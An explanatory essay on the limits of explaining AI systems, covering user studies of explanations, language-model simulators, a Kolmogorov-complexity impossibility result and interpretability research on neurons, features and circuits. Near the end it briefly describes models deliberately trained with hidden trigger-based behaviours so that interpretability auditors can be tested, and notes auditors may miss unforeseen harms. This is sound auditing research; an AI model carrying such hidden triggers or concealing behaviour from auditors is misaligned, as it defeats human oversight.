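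The researchers then built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either the list or the curves. Some had no chatbot, some had a version that only pointed out the limits, and some had the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without help. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

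| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits only | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Some of this improvement may come from a habit of answering "cannot tell". A person who gave that answer every time would get 60 per cent of the ten questions right, while people without a chatbot averaged 49.3 per cent with the list and 40.1 with the curves. But people who had used the full chatbot had also learned to read the explanation better. They did better on the four questions that could be answered from the explanation, for which "cannot tell" was wrong. With the list, they got 80.4 per cent of these right, compared with 67.6 per cent for people without a chatbot.

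People who hadn't used the chatbot missed most of the limits, but they did not rate the explanations as significantly harder to understand than people who had used it. People who had only heard about the limits rated the same list as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, presumably because they noticed what was missing. The experiment measured whether people understood an explanation. Only a further test could show whether this understanding helps them predict the model.

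### Language models in place of people

Researchers use language models as predictors because people are slow and expensive. Mayne and colleagues' main experiment needed 1.26 million predictions, because it covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors each working with and without explanations. But the results apply to people only if the predictors respond to explanations as people do. In the study with 28 people, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, on questions with two possible answers.

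Poché and colleagues found a further problem in tests where a language model, called a simulator, predicts how a smaller program will classify texts, such as film reviews or short biographies of dentists and surgeons. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the program gets half the items wrong, so a simulator that always gives each text's true category should score 50 per cent.

Yet on several sets of texts a simulator scored over 70 per cent when it had only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the program's decisions. The program got half the items right, so even if the simulator agreed with it on all of those, it must also have matched at least 40 per cent of the program's mistakes (50 + 0.4 × 50 = 70). Presumably both misread the same ambiguous texts. A simulator can therefore score highly by solving the task as most language models would.

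Adding explanations changed the predictions little. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, and the fourth got worse. Poor explanations could do as well as good ones. One method characterised "dentist" with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against that class, and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", but the simulator averaged 71.2 per cent with each. Explanations made more difference on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, because the simulator could not rely as much on prior knowledge.

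Poché and colleagues show that hiding the names of the classes, an obvious remedy that they had used in earlier work, creates another shortcut. The names are hidden so that the simulator has to choose between "Class 1" and "Class 2" and can't answer without learning something about the program. But when they tried an "explanation" that simply named the class the program had chosen, it beat every real method. It revealed that Class 1 meant "surgeon", so the simulator could go back to solving the task itself without learning how the program recognises a surgeon.

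Poché and colleagues note that their results do not prove that simulators ignore explanations. They tested fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may use explanations better. A simulator's score means little unless it is compared with the score without explanations, and both Mayne and colleagues and the two studies of self-explanations with follow-up questions report gains on that comparison. Even the gain can greatly understate the value of a good explanation if the simulator relies on its own knowledge, or overstate the value of an explanation that gives away the answer. Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators, unfamiliar tasks and plenty of items that the program gets wrong, and always including an explanation that only gives away the label, as a check.

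Even with these precautions, a simulator would not read the way a person does. A language model can take in a forty-line explanation at once and compare every line with the new case, while a person can hold only a few items in mind and may not finish reading it. An explanation that helps a simulator contains useful information, but only a test on people can show whether they can use it.

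## Can a complete explanation of a large model be short enough to read?

An explanation that leaves something out can mislead people, so the makers of a spam filter might decide to explain it completely. If the filter runs on a language model, they could do this by publishing its code and all its parameters, but the explanation would be very long.

### Fourteen years of reading

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, compare the size of a model with the amount a person can read. A model with 7 billion parameters, which they consider extremely small for 2026, takes up 56 billion bits if each parameter has 8 bits. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, and the average word has 4.6 characters. Someone who read day and night for a year would get through

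238 × 4.6 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 575 million characters

At 7 bits per character, this comes to about 4 billion bits, so the parameters would take 14 years to read. Storing each parameter less precisely, in 4 bits, would cut the reading time to 7 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because nobody reads arbitrary characters as fast as prose. Memorising the parameters would be harder still. The world record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits, and the parameters contain 240,000 times as many bits.

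But even when one complete explanation is long, a shorter one may exist. A file of a billion zeros would take almost two years to read, yet the words "a billion zeros" describe it fully. To show that a good model has no such short description, Suzuki and Wang needed a measure of how short a description can be.

### The shortest program that prints a text

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. The text "01" written a million times has two million digits, but its complexity is very low because a one-line program can print it. The digits of pi look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can calculate them (Grünwald and Vitányi, *Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2008). The results of two million coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly can't be printed by a program much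 shorter than one that lists every digit.

Most texts, like the coin tosses, can't be shortened much, because there are far fewer short programs than texts. Fewer than one in 2ᵏ rows of digits can be produced by a program more than *k* bits shorter than the row itself. For *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in a thousand.

The choice of programming language has only a limited effect on a text's complexity, since a program in one language will run in another if a translator is included. A more serious problem is that no program can calculate the complexity of every text. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first text with a complexity above a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because a text that complex has no short description. Compressing a file puts an upper limit on its complexity, but there is no general way to tell whether it could be compressed further.

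Suzuki and Wang use a conditional version, *C*(*y* | *x*), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer *y* from the question *x*. If the task is to repeat the question, *C*(*y* | *x*) is tiny, however long the question is.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions:

- **A complex environment.** The right answers have a high conditional complexity on average.
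- **Good performance.** The system gives the right answers a high probability.
- **An interpretable explanation.** People can understand it, which requires at least that it is short.
- **Complete faithfulness.** A fixed program can work out from the explanation how likely the system is to give each possible answer, as precisely as anyone wants.

Dropping any one of the four conditions makes the other three possible. In a talk on the result, Suzuki and Wang describe an AI that replies "I am an AI" to every question. One line explains this AI completely, but the AI performs badly. An AI whose only task is to repeat the question performs perfectly and is just as easy to explain, but its environment is simple. The code and parameters of a good chatbot are a completely faithful explanation of it, but nobody can read them. Most existing methods of explanation give up complete faithfulness instead.

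The proof measures performance by log perplexity, −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*), where *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system gives to the right answer. A system that gives it a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one that is certain of it scores 0, so lower is better. Leaving out some small terms, the result is:

average log perplexity + average length of the explanation ≥ average *C*(*y* | *x*)

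In full, with E for the average over questions and their right answers, it is:

E[−log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*)] + E[*L*|*e*ₓ| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*ₓ| + 1)] ≥ E[*C*(*y* | *x*)] + *c*

Here *e*ₓ is a complete explanation of how the system responds to the question *x*, |*e*ₓ| is its length in characters, and *L* is the largest number of bits a character can take. The constant *c* is the same for every system and every question.

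Suppose the right answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits, and the system's log perplexity averages 4,000 bits. Its complete explanations must then average at least about 6,000 bits, or 860 characters of plain English text. A system with lower log perplexity would need longer explanations.

### Turning an explanation into a program

The proof uses the explanation to build a program that prints the right answer. The program consists of a decoder, the explanation and a code, in that order. The decoder is the same for every system. It uses the explanation to work out the probability of each possible answer, and the code picks out the right one.

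To read the code, the decoder lines up the possible answers along a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as wide as its probability. The code is a binary number that falls within the right answer's stretch. A likely answer has a wide stretch, so a few digits can locate it. An answer with a probability of one in 1,024 has a narrow stretch and needs ten digits or slightly more. In general, the code needs at most about −log₂ *Q*(*y* | *x*) + 4 digits.

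The decoder, the explanation and the code together print the answer, so their combined length is at least *C*(*y* | *x*), the length of the shortest program that does so. This gives the inequality, in which the constant accounts for the length of the decoder and the logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends.

The inequality limits how short an explanation can be, while the condition is about whether people can understand it. Researchers have no agreed mathematical definition of interpretability, but a proof of impossibility does not need one. An explanation has to be short enough to read for people to understand it, although being short does not guarantee that they will. So if no short explanation exists, no interpretable one does either.

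Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long explanation might be easy to follow because it is repetitive, like "01" written a million times. They reply that a repetitive explanation always has a short equivalent, which the inequality also excludes. People can also use a long text without reading all of it, as they do with a dictionary. The theorem allows for this because *e*ₓ only has to cover one question, but the length of a single answer then becomes important.

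### How long must the answers be?

A program can print any answer by storing its full text, so an answer's complexity cannot be much greater than its length. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation of a single answer to be much longer than the answer itself. A 500-word answer has about 2,300 characters, or 16,000 bits. Even if the answer had no pattern and the system was certain of it, the inequality would require an explanation that takes only about two minutes to read.

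The inequality requires an explanation that takes a day to read only if the answers take at least a day to read on average, or about 340,000 words. For an explanation that takes a year to read, the answers must average at least 125 million words. In practice, the answers would have to be even longer, because English has many patterns that make it easier to compress.

Suzuki and Wang do not discuss how long the outputs must be, but they do address the related worry that the log perplexity might be close to the complexity of the answers, which would leave nothing for the explanation to supply. Their example is a task with one question, whose only right answer is a long string with no pattern. A system that knows the string has a log perplexity of zero, so its complete explanation must in effect contain the string. This example can require an explanation of any length, but only if the answer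 is at least about as long.

Long answers don't necessarily require long explanations either. A colour picture 1,000 pixels square takes up 24 million bits, which as text would take more than 50 hours to read. But a huge number of pictures would satisfy a request for a cat on a sofa, and the choice among them is partly random. That randomness raises the log perplexity of even the best possible system, so the explanation doesn't have to include it. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a theorem which implies that the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the shortest exact description of how likely each answer is to be right.

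The result is stronger for an explanation that has to cover every question. Suzuki and Wang note that such an explanation must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for a single question. Their proof also works if many questions are treated as one, which supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of a million people. Each birthday carries only about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so an explanation of a single answer needs to contain very little. But if the birthdays follow no pattern, an explanation of how the model answers all the questions must contain all million birthdays, or 8.5 million bits, which would take more than 18 hours to read. About 470 million such facts would take a year of nonstop reading.

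Large language models store a great many unrelated facts, so a complete account of everything a model might output is very probably too long to read. It is less clear how far the rest of their behaviour could be condensed. Suzuki and Wang accept that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of a real environment, and they treat its high complexity as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that programs could not generate text well until large language models arrived. This shows that a short program for the task is hard to find, but not that none exists.

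They also point out that a model's output could be defined to include the values inside the network. That would make the outputs much longer, and the inequality would then apply to a complete account of the network's workings. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers may not need such an account.

### What the reader already knows

The constant *c* depends on the program that interprets the explanation. In the published proof, it lowers the bound by at least three times that program's length. This matters little when the answers are complex enough, because the other terms grow while the constant stays the same. For a particular task, though, the constant could outweigh the other terms. In the extreme case, the interpreting program could already contain the model's parameters, and a single character meaning "that model" would be a complete explanation.

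The explanation's length also excludes what the reader already knows, so an explanation such as "It blocks scams" can be very short. The inequality is also consistent with people's success in predicting a feed that a neural network ranked by toxicity, because they used a concept they already had and only had to say which of two posts would rank higher.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, so a description of a model might fit on a page but take billions of steps to apply to each question. Suzuki and Wang note that current models use the same parameters many times, and suggest that future work could take computing time into account. A limit that included computing time might be closer to what people find hard.

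### Explanations that are nearly right

Complete faithfulness is a strict condition. If a filter blocks a certain message 73.2 per cent of the time, an explanation that implies 73.1 per cent is not completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should aim to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that governments should assume explanations will always be incomplete. They leave the question of how short a nearly faithful explanation can be for future work.

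One of Suzuki and Wang's examples suggests that accepting slightly lower accuracy can make an explanation much shorter. They start with a task that has a short exact description, then make one very complicated answer slightly more likely and another answer slightly less likely. The exact description of the new task can be arbitrarily long, because it has to identify the complicated answer. Yet a system that ignores the change performs almost as well as possible, and a short explanation describes that system completely. Suzuki and Wang use the example to justify their choice of measure, but it also shows that details that hardly matter can make a description very long.

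In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and asks how small the explanation's error can be for a given Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes it). An explanation with lower complexity than the model must differ from it on some input, because otherwise it would give a shorter program for the model than the shortest one. This is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show how often the two differ, which could be on half of all inputs or one in a trillion.

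For models whose output changes only gradually as the input changes, Rao shows that the complexity of an explanation with a small error can grow exponentially with the number of input features. For example, a table that divides each feature into ten ranges and lists the output for every combination needs a hundred entries for two features and a trillion for twelve. A model with a simple structure avoids this growth, as the linear model of flat prices did with one weight for each feature. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs, such as loan applicants similar to the one who asked.

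Rao argues from these results that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error. The argument depends on Rao's explicit use of program length as a measure of how hard something is to understand. But a program of a few lines can be much harder for people to predict than a large network that applies a familiar concept.

### Limits on particular kinds of explanation

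Other impossibility results cover only one form of explanation, but they apply even to explanations that aren't meant to be complete. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Two popular ones, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, produce scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The paper proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for predicting how the output would change if a feature changed. It also finds that running the model on altered inputs can work better. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features by importance when some features carry nearly the same information. Suppose likes and views rise together, and two equally accurate models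 rely on one each. A method that ranks likes against views must either rank them differently for the two models or be wrong about one model. The only way to avoid this is to leave likes and views unranked. The paper proves the general result, and a computer has checked the proof.

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and Mansour (2024) studied when a decision tree of simple yes-or-no questions can imitate a more complicated classifier. They measured a tree's complexity by its depth, the number of questions on its longest path, and found that classifiers fall into three groups. For the first group, no such tree comes close enough. For the second, trees can be as accurate as one likes, but there is no limit on how deep they must be. For the third, a single limit on depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every set of data. A classifier with any general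 guarantee on depth, even a weak one, belongs to this third group. The limit could still be far more questions than a person would want to answer, and the result does not show which group a given neural network belongs to.

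## Can the inside of a large network be put in terms people can hold in mind?

A complete account of a large network would be too long to read, so researchers who study the inside of networks look for partial ones. For example, people could easily hold in mind this explanation of why a language model blocked an email: "It detected an unknown sender and a request for money, and together these led it to classify the email as a scam." To get from billions of arithmetic operations to a sentence like that, researchers divide the network into parts, name them, work out which ones affect which, and discard most of the result.

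### From neurons to internal features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. A series of layers adds to the numbers in this list, and many of the additions come from neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result to the list.

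The AI company Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. This makes neurons less natural to name than they look. In Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Few people have a familiar idea that covers both, so most have to remember the neuron as two things.

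The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, a network has three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so using pairs doesn't let them represent more concepts, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. If the theory is right, researchers have to find the combinations before they can name the concepts.

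Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity. If **x** is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are internal to the network, unlike input features such as the number of links in an email. There may be millions of them, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once as well as for approximating poorly, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any one token. A related tool, the transcoder, uses features to approximate what a layer of neurons does to its input.

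Describing a network's activity with a few features instead of thousands of numbers resembles chunking, in which people remember several items as one pattern they have already learned. But training selects features for how well they approximate those numbers, not for whether people recognise them. A feature saves room in someone's memory only if they can match it to something they know.

### Naming a feature from examples

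To name a feature or a neuron, a researcher usually looks through the passages or images that activate it most and asks what they have in common. Like someone trying to work out why certain posts appear in their social media feed, the researcher can test only the explanations they think of.

AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, an introduction for newcomers, explained that as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no underlying feature that would account for the cat-and-car neuron. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of single neurons at OpenAI, now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If he is right, one concept was enough to explain the neuron, but people looking at pictures of cats and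 cars may have missed it for years.

Researchers' tools can also hide the right concept. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron in a language model that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated things. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool didn't reveal this because it analysed only the words that came before.

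*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron that adds the name "John" to the model's output in two settings, a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The name links the two settings, but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention it. Someone who compared the texts might instead look for a link between hacking and the Bible.

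The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also make its concept seem narrower than it is. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A researcher who saw only the top examples would label it "Trump" and miss these associations. The label also depends on which texts the researcher searches, and Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

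### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A label covers only one part of a network. To explain an answer, researchers trace how the parts affect one another, a method called circuit tracing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

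They first used a kind of transcoder to replace the model's neurons with 30 million features. They then calculated how much each feature active on this prompt contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between the two. This produced a graph whose points are features and whose links are contributions.

Such a graph is far too large to take in, so the next step is to prune it. In an example with invented numbers, the feature that makes the model output "Austin" receives a total push of 10. A Texas feature supplies 5, a feature for naming capitals supplies 2, a Dallas feature supplies 1, and 200 other features supply 0.01 each. Pruning the 200 leaves three links that account for 80 per cent of the push. Emmanuel Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues reported similar results in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), where pruning typically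 removed nine tenths of the points and left the graph explaining a fifth less of the behaviour. The pruned graphs often still had hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links.

The researchers therefore grouped the remaining features by hand. Several features about Texas became one group called "Texas", and others became "capital" or "say Austin". In the finished diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "say Austin". The diagram is easy to follow because it has only a few labels and each step combines only a few things. It also links "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", as though the model had partly memorised the pairing.

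Grouping features is chunking by hand, and it works because readers already know what Texas is. It also relies heavily on the researcher's judgement. A researcher who expects the model to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin will look for Texas features. If a feature responds to both Texas and cattle ranches, they have to decide whether it belongs in the group, and the diagram won't show that they made this decision.

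Lindsey and colleagues checked their grouping by changing the features and seeing what the model did. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model stopped answering "Austin". When they replaced it with California features taken from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing a group that reflected only the researchers' expectations would be unlikely to have these effects.

However, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Anthropic wrote in a summary of the work that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If every attempt took three hours, including the failures, researchers would need about twelve hours for each prompt they explained. The method also didn't explain why the model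 attended to particular earlier words, so it couldn't explain answers that depended on this.

Some of this has since become easier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons, without training a second network. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours, which could take over part of the grouping. But in July 2026, Keller and Eisenmann still judged in *Understanding Large Language Models* that such methods were far from explaining everything language models do.

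### How well can people read a single unit?

The value of a traced circuit depends on how accurate its labels are. Researchers can use forward simulation to test whether people understand a single unit, such as a neuron. In a typical experiment with an image-recognition network, participants see some images that activate a unit strongly and some that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it more.

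Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment on Inception v1 to test feature visualisations, synthetic images made to activate a unit as much as possible. Researchers had relied on these images to work out what units respond to. People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time after seeing them, and 92 per cent of the time after seeing ordinary photographs that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The photographs may have helped more because people have chunks ready for a photograph of a dog's ear but not for a swirl of ear-like textures.

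Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel (2023) then asked whether larger vision models have more readable units. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor models trained on more data had more readable units. None of the modern models was easier to read than Inception v1, which was almost ten years old, and some of the newest seemed harder.

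In a follow-up, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a readability measure that a computer can calculate from images. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that the better a model classified images, the less readable its units tended to be.

These experiments use easy comparisons. The new images come from the extremes of a unit's range, like the test pairs in Popowski and colleagues' experiment with feeds, so a person can do well with only a rough idea of the unit. The participants also didn't have to name the concept or combine several units, both of which are needed to read a circuit.

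Researchers now often use one language model to judge how understandable the parts of another are. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described the passages that most activated a neuron. Using only that description, it then sorted 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time for a network designed to have few active neurons, and about 61 per cent of the time for a comparable ordinary network. The readable neurons included one for loud sounds and one for the moral at the end of a story.

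### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some looked meaningful by chance.

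*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It describes a test on BERT, a small language model, with all its parameters set at random, so it had learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis found several patterns of activity that went with positive or negative reviews. Researchers who examine 200 unrelated patterns and accept any result that would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time should expect about ten false discoveries.

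A statistical correction removes most errors of this kind, but other kinds are harder to remove. The paper also describes a probe, a simple program trained to read a fact off a network's activity. The probe could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the network was random and had learned nothing about reviews. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn which numbers go with "dreadful". A probe can therefore find information in the activity that the network doesn't use.

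The problem extends to the methods that produce labels and circuits. According to the paper, other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features that seem interpretable in random networks, and have produced plausible circuits for random networks too. A readable label is therefore weak evidence on its own. Texts about the law share many words, so even a random network may respond to them in similar ways, and a researcher who sees twenty such texts will immediately think of "law".

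The paper recommends applying the same method to a copy of the network with random parameters and counting only what the trained network adds. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

It would not solve what the paper presents as the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. This can happen because the data are not enough to choose between them, or because the network has several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. If researchers switch off one mechanism and the behaviour continues, they may wrongly conclude that it did nothing. In the Dallas example, the route through Texas and the direct link from Dallas both lead to "Austin", so even in this simple case an account with a single route would be incomplete. The experiment that produced "Sacramento" is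 strong evidence that the Texas route matters, but it can't show that the diagram is the only good description.

The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network and judging it by how well it predicts what the network will do, including when researchers alter the network. Psychologists apply a similar standard to mental models, which only have to be functional.

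### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He helped discover the best-known examples of tangled neurons and now thinks he and others misread them.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as an example of superposition, with the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now points out that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure, although this one helped persuade the field that superposition was common.

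Some neurons in Inception v1 are hard to interpret, especially in its last layer, where early researchers could make sense of almost none. Cammarata blames weak tools and faults in the network's design. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret once later improvements to the design are added, with no change in the model's size or training data. He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together as superposition would predict.

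Cammarata's result is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that modern vision models are no more readable than Inception v1. The two may still be compatible, because Cammarata improved one design and judged its neurons with new tools, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared very different models and asked people who saw only a few images. A fair test would have the same kind of participants judge Cammarata's improved network.

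The essay also reports preliminary checks of a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures of jobs to neurons branching out as they learn. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

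That example also shows how much the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one thing. Someone who knows the neuron's history can remember it as one concept, while someone who sees only the examples might count two. Cammarata calls the figure a rough guide and says it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one views as "one thing".

The same news summary gives second-hand accounts of three responses to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University described it as little more than a hunch that left the basic problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings, and thought the essay would make the public expect too much of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much.

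Potts's description was reasonable in October, since the essay was a self-described working hypothesis and its figures for language models were preliminary. Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent probably measure different things, so they need not conflict. Researchers could label most neurons in a model and still be unable to explain most of what the neurons do together. Cammarata agrees that he has not found a full solution and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

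Nanda's view fits the direction his team had already taken. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and seven colleagues described moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to safety problems on which they could measure progress.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay from the same company. They studied a model made of many blocks of neurons called experts, only a few of which run for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent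 of the cases they sampled.

These results support Cammarata's claim about single neurons. It is harder to say how many neurons a person would have to consider together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token if each model's error may rise by at most 2.9 per cent. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total.

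| Model family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The group also noted that Tigges and colleagues had not counted one block of neurons, which is always on. When that block is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, not 7.8 per cent.

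Shone and Dunlap's results on facts also suggest that working out how neurons combine is the hard part. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that concepts do overlap in the running list of numbers that neurons read from and add to, because the need to save space is greater there. If that is right, researchers could understand each neuron and still have trouble understanding the information that passes between them.

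### When machines write the labels

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token, and reading a five-word label for each would take about 100 hours. People can't write that many labels either, so they use AI systems to write them. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used one language model to explain another's neurons, and found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used in 2026 do much better, partly because they can run experiments on a neuron instead of only reading examples.

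Tigges and colleagues tested the agents' descriptions in three ways. First, a second model used a description to tell whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Finally, a model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

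These are much better tests than asking whether a label sounds right, and the second measures whether the label captures what the model uses. But 95 per cent accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 passages in 100,000, and a description is right for 95 per cent of the passages that activate it and 95 per cent of those that do not. Using the description to pick out the passages that activate the neuron would give 95 correct passages and 4,995 wrong ones, so fewer than one in fifty would be correct.

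The judges in these tests were also language models. A description that lets a model predict a neuron's behaviour may be too detailed for a person to use. A similar gap appeared with explanations of whole models, which people and simulators read very differently. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions are concise, which helps, but someone would still need to repeat the detection test with human participants.

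An automated labelling agent can examine far more examples and test many more hypotheses than a person can, but people can still take in only so much. Someone has to condense thousands of good labels into a few sentences, and if another AI system does this, the reader sees only the last summary. They can't recover what it left out, and they can't check it against the labels because there are too many to read.

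People can check some summaries by their results, though. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as responding differently to a secret trigger. Information about neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could tell whether the auditor was right without following all its reasoning. But the readable parts of a network are not always the most useful. For detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

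Planted behaviours are easier to detect than the ones people most want to find. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original aim of looking inside networks was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it. Researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, so an AI auditor could find all of those and still omit something nobody had considered from its summary.

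## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

A summary of what happens inside a network can only use concepts that its readers have. People could predict a feed that ranked posts by toxicity because they already knew what toxic posts look like. If a network relies on a pattern that nobody has a concept for, people would have to learn a new concept. Chess is a good test of whether they can, because programs play far better than any human, and researchers can easily check whether a player has started to choose the moves a program would.

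### Searching AlphaZero for new concepts

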